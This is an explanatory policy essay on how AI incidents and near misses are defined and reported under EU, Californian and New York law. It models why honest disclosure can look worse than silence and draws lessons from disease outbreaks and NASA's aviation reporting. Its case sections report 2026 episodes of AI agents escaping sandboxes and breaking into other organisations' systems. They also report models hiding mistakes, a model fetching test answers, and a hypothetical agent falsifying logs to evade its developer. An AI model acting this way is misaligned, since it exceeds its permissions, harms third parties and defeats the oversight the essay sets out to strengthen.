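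Suppose an event qualifies under both laws. The developer's engineers have good reason to believe on 6 March that it happened, and they confirm it on 20 March. The report would be due by 9 March in New York and, on Route Fifty's reading, by 4 April in California. California's rule would then give developers more time to report if they investigate slowly, which is the wrong incentive.

For judging safety culture, however, the deadline for the final report matters more than the deadline for the first, because a company can rarely explain the cause within 72 hours. Article 73 lets the provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, and the code of practice requires a final report. The American laws leave any follow-up to the developer. An exchange could therefore receive a prompt report from New York that is of little use to a foreign reader because it doesn't include what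 the developer learned.

### One break-in under each definition

Suppose a Californian company is testing an unreleased AI agent's programming skills. The agent escapes the test environment, enters a French firm's server and reads some files. It changes nothing, and nobody notices any harm. The company discovers the break-in two days later through its own monitoring. (Developers had real incidents of this general kind in 2026.) The company also sells other models in Europe, and the model behind the agent exceeds the American computing threshold.

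Under the OECD's definition, whether the event is an AI incident depends on what the files contained. If they contained customers' personal details, the agent may have caused a breach of legally protected rights, and the event is an AI incident. If they contained cafeteria menus, the event is more naturally classed as an AI hazard, since the same access could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD framework itself does not require a report in either case.

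Article 73 does not apply, because the company has not placed the agent on the EU market as a high-risk system.

It is harder to tell whether Article 55 applies. It requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and its clause on incidents does not mention release. But the break-in must still count as a serious incident. If the files held personal data, a regulator could well find a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory of the code would then have 15 days from learning of its model's involvement to report to the AI Office. If the files held no personal data, it is less clear whether the break-in counts, and a cautious company would probably report it anyway.

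In California the company most likely has nothing to report. Nobody stole the model's weights. The company arguably lost control of the agent, but the law counts this only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk can materialise through an unsupervised cyberattack, but reading a few files does far less than $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause could change the answer. If the agent falsified its activity log to hide the break-in from its developer, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The exception for tests would not apply, because the company designed this test to measure programming skills, not to provoke deception. The clause would not cover an agent that used access left open to it and logged its actions accurately.

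New York's answer would be the same, with 72 hours instead of 15 days. Until January 2027 the RAISE Act requires nothing.

The French firm may have its own reporting duties under data protection or cybersecurity law. If it reports, the record in France could describe a break-in by an unknown intruder without mentioning AI.

An event like this would help a foreign official judge the company, but in most versions of the example no AI law clearly requires the company to report it.

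An earlier version of New York's law came closer to covering this case. According to the National Law Review, its reportable events included the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The agent's escape from its test environment looks like the last of these. But Sidhu and colleagues note that this version tied safety incidents to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the company might still have argued that the break-in did not qualify.

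### Why near misses are the better evidence

Serious incidents are too rare to reveal much about a developer. If one developer averages a serious incident every five years, another averages one every two and a half years, and the incidents are independent, the first has an 82% chance of having none in a given year and the second has a 67% chance. In more than half of all years, neither would have a serious incident to report.

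Near misses are more frequent, so a reader has something to examine every year. As in the hospital example, outsiders seldom notice them, so the developer must rely mainly on its own monitoring. Automated monitoring alone is not enough even for ordinary incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A detailed near-miss report therefore shows that someone at the developer was monitoring the system.

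A count of near misses shows much less because, like any count, it depends on the reporting rate. A company that knew foreign governments admired near-miss reports might also be tempted to send hundreds of trivial ones. A definition has to keep these out without excluding the reports that matter.

### What counts as a near miss for AI

Air traffic controllers can measure how close two aircraft came to each other, but AI developers have no comparable measure for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list distinguishing incidents from near misses as an open problem in the field, and found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Some public databases include them. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts "near harm" events, but its entries depend on someone outside the developer hearing about them.

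One workable test is to record an event if something happened that the developer did not intend, and one more failure or slightly worse luck would have led to harm. Three common situations show where this test works and where it is hard to apply.

A blocked harmful output is usually not a near miss. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison and a filter blocks the answer, the filter is working normally. A popular product may block thousands of such answers a day, and recording each one would make other events hard to find.

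But developers often use several layers of protection. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower checks that follow, and periodic reviews of the logs. Suppose the filter misses the poison instructions and a log review finds them a week later, after the user has closed the window without acting on them. This is a near miss because only the user's inaction prevented harm. An output that gets past every layer except the last is also a near miss. The hospital agent's attempt to delete patient records is one too if the permission check was the only safeguard against it.

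A failed evaluation, in which a model does something dangerous during a test, is normally a test result, because the testers set out to see whether the model would do it and built a safe place for it to happen. California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception follows similar reasoning. The result becomes a near miss if the model's actions get beyond the safe place, as in the break-in above, or if the model does something harmful that the testers were not looking for and had no means of containing.

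Another awkward case arises when a developer discovers that an old evaluation was faulty and that the model it has been selling for six months has a dangerous ability. As far as the developer knows, nobody has misused the model. This is still a near miss, because the safeguard that should have delayed the release failed.

Developers stop training runs for many reasons, including broken hardware, rising costs and disappointing results, so a stopped run alone is weak evidence about safety. If a developer stops a run because the model began probing systems it had no permission to use, the record should list the probing as the event and the stop as the corrective action. If the developer stops a run as a precaution before anything has happened, there may be no event to record, though the decision may still reflect well on the company. An exchange could accept voluntary reports of such decisions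 without counting them as near misses.

The phrase "one more failure" is the weak point in the test, because a company can nearly always claim that it had another safeguard in reserve, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise. A developer could reduce this problem by listing, before anything goes wrong, the safeguards it relies on. After an event, the developer's staff can then check which safeguards failed and which held. California already requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, so some would have a starting point for this list.

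The developer also has to keep the evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission warns that signs of an approaching serious incident are easily lost or overwritten before a provider realises anything has happened, so it wants providers to track this information in advance. Tracking matters even more for near misses, which may look unimportant until a second one occurs.

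### Short lists and long lists

Supporters of a short list of reportable events have good arguments. A company that can be fined for not reporting an event needs to know exactly which events to report, and "an injury occurred" is much easier to apply than "an injury could have occurred". Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wider reporting duty increases the work for both companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to read every report. Countries are also more likely to agree on deaths than on near misses.

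Some researchers want companies to report all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity, for two reasons. Harms that look trivial one at a time can become serious when they happen to many people, and new kinds of failure may not fit any category that lawmakers thought of in advance.

The case for a longer list is stronger for an exchange meant to provide evidence of safety culture. If the list included only events that caused death or injury, a careful developer and a careless but lucky one would both send blank records for years. But applying fines and 72-hour deadlines to every near miss would be a mistake, because companies would hand the reports to their lawyers, who would argue that no reportable event had occurred.

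Governments can avoid much of this conflict by using two lists. The first would be short and cover urgent events, with firm deadlines like those in existing law. The second would be longer and cover events for the routine exchange, perhaps every three months. Quarterly reporting should be feasible, since large frontier developers in California already send the state, by default every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

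### A minimum set of events

Governments that want a record of this kind could start by asking developers to report the following:

- any AI incident that involves death, serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or comparable damage, even if the company has already reported it under medical or cybersecurity rules;
- any case in which an AI system enters a computer system or obtains data without permission, during testing and training as well as in use;
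- any theft, unauthorised copying or escape of a frontier model's weights;
- any use of deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke it;
- any period in which a safeguard against serious harm was not working on a released model, even if nobody took advantage of it;
- any other event in which only the last remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented serious harm.

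Only the first of these requires that harm has occurred. The break-in at the French firm would clearly be on the list, whatever the files contained. The last item will cause the most arguments, and governments may want to try it with a few willing companies before relying on it.

Each report should give the date the event began and the date somebody noticed it. The gap between them shows how long the problem went undetected, which the Californian form would not necessarily reveal. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for start, end and detection dates, but as Sidhu and colleagues point out, "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Reports shared through an exchange should include both of these end dates, as well as who found the problem, which safeguards failed, which one held, and what the developer changed as a result.

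## Why honest disclosure can look worse than silence

A developer that reported every event on this list would soon have a longer record of failures than a competitor that reported none, and an official comparing the two might well prefer the competitor. This reporting paradox can arise even when the official is sensible and fair, because the evidence sometimes does count against the developer that reported.

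### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a foreign official judging a developer thinks it is equally likely to be careful or careless. In any year, a careful developer has a serious event with probability 0.3 and a careless one with probability 0.6. No developer has more than one a year, and the official sees only whether the developer discloses an event.

Suppose careful and careless developers both disclose 20% of their events. Of 100 careful developers, 30 have an event and 6 disclose it. Of 100 careless developers, 60 have an event and 12 disclose it. Only 6 of the 18 developers that disclose an event are careful, so an official who sees a disclosure should lower her estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 33%. Of the 182 developers that disclose nothing, 94 are careful, so if she sees no disclosure, her estimate should rise to 52%. A developer that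 has had an event will therefore seem more likely to be careful if it hides the event than if it discloses it.

Now suppose careful developers disclose 50% of their events and careless ones disclose 10%. Then 15 careful developers and 6 careless ones disclose an event, so when a developer discloses, the official's belief that it is careful rises to 71%.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds:

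odds of "careful" after a disclosure = odds before × (careful event rate × careful disclosure rate) ÷ (careless event rate × careless disclosure rate)

A disclosure helps the developer only if it raises the odds, which requires that

careful disclosure rate ÷ careless disclosure rate > careless event rate ÷ careful event rate

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so careful developers must be more than twice as likely as careless ones to disclose an event. The condition does not depend on the official's starting belief, so a suspicious official and a trusting one should revise their beliefs in the same direction, provided they agree about the rates.

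| Careful developers disclose | Careless developers disclose | Belief in "careful" after a disclosure | Belief in "careful" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 71% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 33% | 64% |

Even if a law forced every developer to report every event, and they all obeyed, a report would still lower the official's belief to 33% (last row), because careless developers have twice as many events. But silence would mean that nothing had happened. An honest developer would look worse only in comparison with developers that had fewer events, which is how a record ought to work.

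The disclosure rate here is the share of all events that a developer reports, so it depends on detection as well as willingness. Suppose careful developers detect 80% of their events, careless ones detect 20%, and both disclose half of what they detect. The disclosure rates are then 40% and 10%, and a disclosure raises the official's belief that the developer is careful to 67%. A report can therefore count in careful developers' favour even if they are no more honest than careless ones, as long as they detect more of their events and the official knows it.

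Near misses should be easier to admit than serious events because nearly every developer has some. If 90% of careful developers and 96% of careless ones have a near miss in a given year, careful developers need to be only about 7% more likely than careless ones to report it for a report to count in a developer's favor. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, but the general pattern seems right, which is another reason to include near misses in an exchange.

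The official has to guess the disclosure rates, because she cannot see what silent developers are hiding. If she assumes that careful and careless developers disclose equally often, reporting makes a developer look worse, so careful developers have a reason to keep quiet and her assumption comes true. If she assumes that careful developers disclose far more, reporting makes any developer look more careful. Careless developers would then start to disclose too, and the ratio of careful to careless disclosure rates would drift back towards two. Poor detection limits this imitation, because a developer cannot report an event that it never noticed.

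### When readers should distrust silence

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that silence should count as bad news. Suppose ten developers take a safety test, each gets a different whole-number score from 1 to 10, and any developer can prove its score at no cost. The developer with a 10 publishes. Readers now know that the silent developers scored 9 or less, with an average of 5, so the developer with a 9 gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain, so readers can infer that a silent developer got the lowest score.

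The argument fails when readers do not know whether there was anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose ten more developers never took the test, and readers cannot tell them apart from those that took it and kept quiet. Readers have no reason to think the untested developers are worse than average, so they would estimate their scores at 5.5. If the developers that scored 1 to 4 also stay silent, the 14 silent developers average about 4.6. The developer with a 4 then does better by staying quiet, while the developer with a 5 does better by publishing, so low scorers can stay hidden indefinitely even when readers reason perfectly.

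AI incidents are much closer to Dye's case. An official who hears nothing from a developer cannot tell whether it had no incidents, missed them or concealed them. A developer that had no incidents in a year can't easily prove it, because only an outsider with access to its logs could confirm the claim.

In practice, many people do not distrust silence even when they should. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be less sceptical, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

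Officials reading foreign incident records would get very little feedback. An official who wrongly trusted a silent country might not discover the mistake for years, if ever. Unlike diplomats, the receivers in the game had no history with the senders, so they had no old suspicions to affect how they interpreted silence.

A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. An exchange could do this for governments with little effort. It could list the developers that submitted nothing in each period and revisit those entries whenever an unreported event came to light.

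### What happened to countries that reported outbreaks

Governments have faced this problem for decades with infectious disease. On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the World Health Organization (WHO), which named it Omicron two days later. Within days, the United Kingdom, European Union members and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for good science. Dutch health officials then found the variant in samples that predated the South African report, which showed that it had reached Europe before the restrictions began.

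Other governments imposed these restrictions to slow the virus, and they could do so without thinking South Africa had been careless. But a health minister watching from another country would have learned that an early report can hurt the country that makes it, whatever the motive behind the response.

The International Health Regulations, which WHO first issued under another name in 1951, required countries to report cholera, yellow fever and plague within 24 hours, but WHO could not enforce this. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, an article in WHO's journal, countries often failed to report because they feared unwarranted damage to travel and trade, and they justified their silence by pointing to what had happened to countries that reported earlier.

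A government may report an outbreak late because it failed to notice it sooner or because it was reluctant to disclose it, and researchers have tried to separate the two causes. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) uses data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and finds evidence that unwillingness, as well as weak surveillance, causes delays. The two causes need different remedies in AI too, because better monitoring tools will not make a company or a government report something it would prefer to hide.

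Rewards can also affect whether countries report. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. In 1987 an outbreak linked to the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, led to stricter requirements for travellers. In later years, countries that reported meningitis could get help with vaccines. The study finds that restrictions discouraged reporting and assistance encouraged it. For AI, the equivalent assistance might be technical help in tracing a failure or early access to what other members had learned about similar failures, though neither would do much for a developer worried about a lawsuit.

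Silence can also be costly. In early 2003, the first information about the respiratory disease SARS came from phone and internet messages in China's Guangdong province and from private reporting networks. According to the Transparency Policy Project, those messages led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. Public fears fed by a lack of reliable information contributed to an estimated $40 billion in economic costs.

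The threat of exposure gives developers a reason to disclose only if readers think better of those that come forward. Suppose outsiders uncover half of the events that the two kinds of developer hide. If careful developers disclose 50% of their events and careless ones 10%, the official's belief that a developer is careful falls to 22% after exposure but rises to 71% after voluntary disclosure, so hiding an event is a bad gamble. If both kinds disclose 20%, however, exposure and disclosure both lead to 33%, while a developer that hides its event has an even chance of escaping notice and ending up at 56%.

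### How AI developers disclosed their incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026 several AI developers found that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The incidents became public in quite different ways.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that five days later OpenAI acknowledged its unreleased models were responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says OpenAI then gave a detailed account on 26 August.

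OpenAI's disclosure was quick but only partly voluntary. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The break-in was already public by 21 July. OpenAI added who was responsible, which investigators might have worked out anyway.

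Other events involving OpenAI came out more slowly. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. After Reuters revealed the takeover in early September, OpenAI said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of shared software, only after third parties had reported it.

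In the Australian case, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to the websites of several government bodies during training in June. The most serious intrusion was into a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where a model downloaded internal files and login credentials. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records. SMARTmania's Czech report *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* says the company apologised publicly on 28 September and admitted it should have given the authorities its first findings sooner. On 4 October the list of affected bodies grew from four to five. OpenAI is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend by the end of the year how to improve the reporting of such incidents.

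Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched for incidents of its own after OpenAI's disclosure. 衡宇 (2026), in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, says that the company reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and traces the breaches back to April. The organisations had apparently been exposed for months before Anthropic noticed, but the company found the breaches itself and published them.

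Meta followed in early August, disclosing that one of its models had left a test environment and hacked another company, according to Digital Trends' *AI models keep escaping their sandboxes*.

| Event | When it happened | How it became public | What followed by mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face reported it on 16 July; OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July | Demands from a group of states; California investigation and lawsuit |
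| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July after its own review | California said it was examining the company |
| Meta's model hacks another company | Not stated in press accounts | Meta disclosed it in early August | No lawsuit reported |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Reuters revealed it in early September | Criticism; OpenAI promised new disclosure criteria |
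| OpenAI's models enter Australian government sites | June | OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September | Australian expert group; mentioned in California's lawsuit |

### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or safety limits a model is supposed to follow. Most of the six cases were small, such as models hiding mistakes from users or uploading files to the internet without permission. Most would belong in a routine exchange and would never warrant an emergency notification. The earliest case dated from October 2025 and took about 11 months to reach the public.

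Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, so the deadlines apply to the least serious events.

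OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. The company's own figures support that warning. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told the attorney general's office that more than 80 had occurred during testing. OpenAI had therefore made at most about a third of them public. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's allegations.

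Readers tend to count reported incidents. StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*, a Romanian article that draws on TechCrunch, cites a public tally called Felony Bench, which in August listed seven cybersecurity incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta. All three companies had reported breaches themselves. A developer that hadn't looked for incidents or published any would have scored zero, the best possible result.

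### What Chinese developers disclosed

We found no comparable report by a Chinese developer about its own testing. In the two Chinese cases that became public, the information came from foreign companies.

On 7 August Frontier Security, an American firm, said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had left a test environment and fetched the answers to its test from a public website. The model did not attack anyone. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Moonshot did not immediately comment, and 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026) reports that it later declined to comment to a Chinese newspaper. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had made the testing software, called Frontier Security's account inaccurate and irresponsible and blamed the firm's test setup. Frontier Security replied that it had used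 the default settings.

In the other case, the Canadian developer Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

A summary for officials could easily misstate who disclosed an incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* includes Moonshot among the companies that reported incidents months after the fact, but Frontier Security found the behaviour in its own test and published it. An official who credited Moonshot with candour or blamed it for delay on this basis would be judging the company on a report it did not make.

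The absence of Chinese disclosures is also weak evidence about Chinese developers. They may conceal incidents, or they may not look for them. They may also have fewer. The Chinese newspaper cites test results in which Chinese models were clearly less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American ones, and a model that cannot break into a company's servers will not do so by accident. Any of these explanations would account for the silence, so an official would need other information to choose between them.

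Moonshot releases its model's weights, so outsiders can run their own tests, as Frontier Security did. But they cannot see what happened during Moonshot's training or internal testing, and internal testing is where OpenAI's losses of control happened.

### Whether early disclosers fared worse

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within about two weeks of the intrusion's start, and it has faced the heaviest consequences of any developer. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. California opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November. Anthropic disclosed breaches that went back more than three months and has faced much lighter consequences. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*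 reports, though, that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was examining both companies.

A developer's lawyers could easily conclude that fast disclosure is dangerous, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives them some support. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures and mentions incidents the company had begun to publish voluntarily. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A lawyer who read this would probably advise a client to publish less about small events, which are the ones a routine exchange between countries needs most.

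But California also accuses OpenAI of secrecy in the same lawsuit. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew of, answered subpoenas mainly with material that was already public, and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If these allegations are true, OpenAI is in trouble partly because it disclosed too little. OpenAI disputes this account and says that it published a detailed technical report, paid for an independent one and notified the affected organisations.

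The severity of the events is an even simpler explanation for California's investigation. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. California would very likely have investigated an attack of that size however it came to light, and Hugging Face had already made it public.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. If so, the inquiry was not a penalty for that disclosure.

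It is unclear which company was the most candid. OpenAI was the fastest to disclose in the Hugging Face case, but it was slow in Australia and said nothing about the German wiki until a journalist asked. Anthropic took longer to disclose its breaches but found them without a victim's help. Even if candour had no effect on punishment, the most candid of three developers would be punished most heavily one time in three by chance. The 2026 cases are compatible with a penalty for honesty, a penalty for secrecy, or punishment that depends only on the harm done.

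An admission can end up in court. California based its suit on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which apply to businesses generally. A government therefore cannot protect developers' reports just by writing a lenient AI reporting law, because other laws will still apply to the same facts.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but even then a court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably hurt it more.

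### What the details of a report can change

In the worked example, the official learned only that an event had happened. She would learn more from a real report, and the details can outweigh the damage done by the admission.

Suppose again that careful and careless developers both disclose 20% of their events, so that a disclosure lowers her belief in "careful" to 33%. Suppose also that the developer's own staff found the problem in 80% of careful developers' reports and 20% of careless developers' reports. If staff found the problem in the report she is reading, the odds that the developer is careful rise fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1, and her belief recovers to 67%. If a victim found it, her belief drops to 11%. These figures are hypothetical, like the earlier ones, but they show why two reports of similar break-ins can deserve opposite reactions.

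Bonta drew this kind of conclusion when he sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The break-in alone would not support that claim. The allegation that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks supports it better, and so does the company's admission, reported by NPR, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

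By the same standard, Anthropic's search of its old evaluations counts somewhat in its favour, but the months that passed before the search count against it. OpenAI's later record is also mixed. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, another agent left its test environment during a training run. California's complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes. That is a great improvement on hearing about it from the victim. The complaint also says the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

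## Choosing who receives reports and how reporters are protected

An incident report has to change hands at least twice before a foreign official can read it. The developer sends it to its own government, which then decides what to send abroad. The developer worries about fines and lawsuits, while the government worries that other countries will shut out its companies' products, as they shut out travellers from southern Africa after the Omicron report. A promise that removes one of these fears may not reduce the other.

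### Why American pilots report to NASA

American aviation has the best-known answer to the first problem. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

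The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA recognised pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots or airlines, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

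NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing taxiway marking, they can send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. An analyst may also phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt and destroys the original report. The more useful reports go into a public database, without anything that could identify the people involved.

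The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the FAA not to ask NASA for the reports and NASA not to hand them over. The exceptions are reports of crimes, which go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. NASA leaves the names in both kinds of report. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

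Reporters also get some protection if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
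- the pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have become aware of it.

Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but a finding of violation uses up the waiver for five years.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who also flies, describes mishearing a controller because another radio call drowned out part of the message. He thought he was cleared into a busy airport's airspace when the controller had told him to remain clear of it, and he flew through a corner of it without doing any damage. He reported the event to NASA because it had no interest in blaming him and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity. Lawyers who advise AOPA's members recommend filing for the immunity, according to AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*.

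The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. NASA credits the reports with helping to shape several safety measures, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

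### Adapting the system to AI developers

Most reports to NASA come from individuals, and a pilot does not need the airline's permission to file one. A similar system for AI could take reports directly from engineers, who may know about near misses that their managers decided not to pass on. The law would have to protect these engineers from their employers as well as from the regulator.

Removing names protects AI companies less well than it protects aviation workers. Thousands of pilots, cabin crew and mechanics file reports every month, so a reader can rarely guess who wrote one. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a report says that hundreds of agents broke into a site that hosts AI models, readers can identify OpenAI even if its name is deleted.

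Reports that keep names hidden are poor evidence of competence. NASA destroys the original reports it receives, so it could not tell a foreign official whether a particular airline had repeated a mistake.

The FAA has a separate policy for companies, which fits the second aim better. The agency forgoes civil penalties when a company detects its own violation and promptly discloses it (FAA, 2023). According to another FAA circular, the company must also take prompt corrective action. The company reports to the regulator under its own name. A similar policy for AI would produce a record of who found each failure and what they changed. However, a developer would have to trust the regulator itself, which the FAA thought pilots would be unwilling to do.

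### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for the principle that an organisation should not punish honest mistakes but should punish reckless or deliberate violations. Punishing every mistake would make people hide them, but without any punishment reckless people would carry on. The FAA's waiver applies this principle by covering only inadvertent violations.

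Suppose an engineer gives the hospital's file-tidying agent access to patient records because two settings have nearly the same name. This is an honest mistake, and the useful response is to rename the settings. A second engineer is reckless. She leaves the access in place to meet a deadline, although she knows it is dangerous and a colleague has told her to remove it. A third leaves it in place because everyone on the team does and no manager has objected. His case is the hardest, and probably the most common. Punishing him would teach his teammates to keep quiet, and most of the fault lies with the managers who let the habit develop.

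The principle is even harder to apply to a whole company, because companies seldom act inadvertently in the way that a pilot mishears a radio call. Somebody decides how closely to monitor an agent during a test, and usually considers the cost. The gaps that OpenAI has admitted in monitoring its agents may have come from a reasonable judgement that turned out badly, or from knowingly running a serious risk. The answer depends on what the managers knew at the time.

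A reporting law could therefore withhold protection when a company's records show that managers knew of a specific danger and ignored it. Staff might then stop writing warnings down. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect the records to be used in court. The law would also need to require companies to keep their logs and safety warnings, with a penalty for destroying them.

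### What other industries make compulsory

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report. They suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system.

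Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. It can bring in a lot of information. By one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. It may also change behaviour. One study found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general.

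But companies look for gaps in such laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap received 13% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

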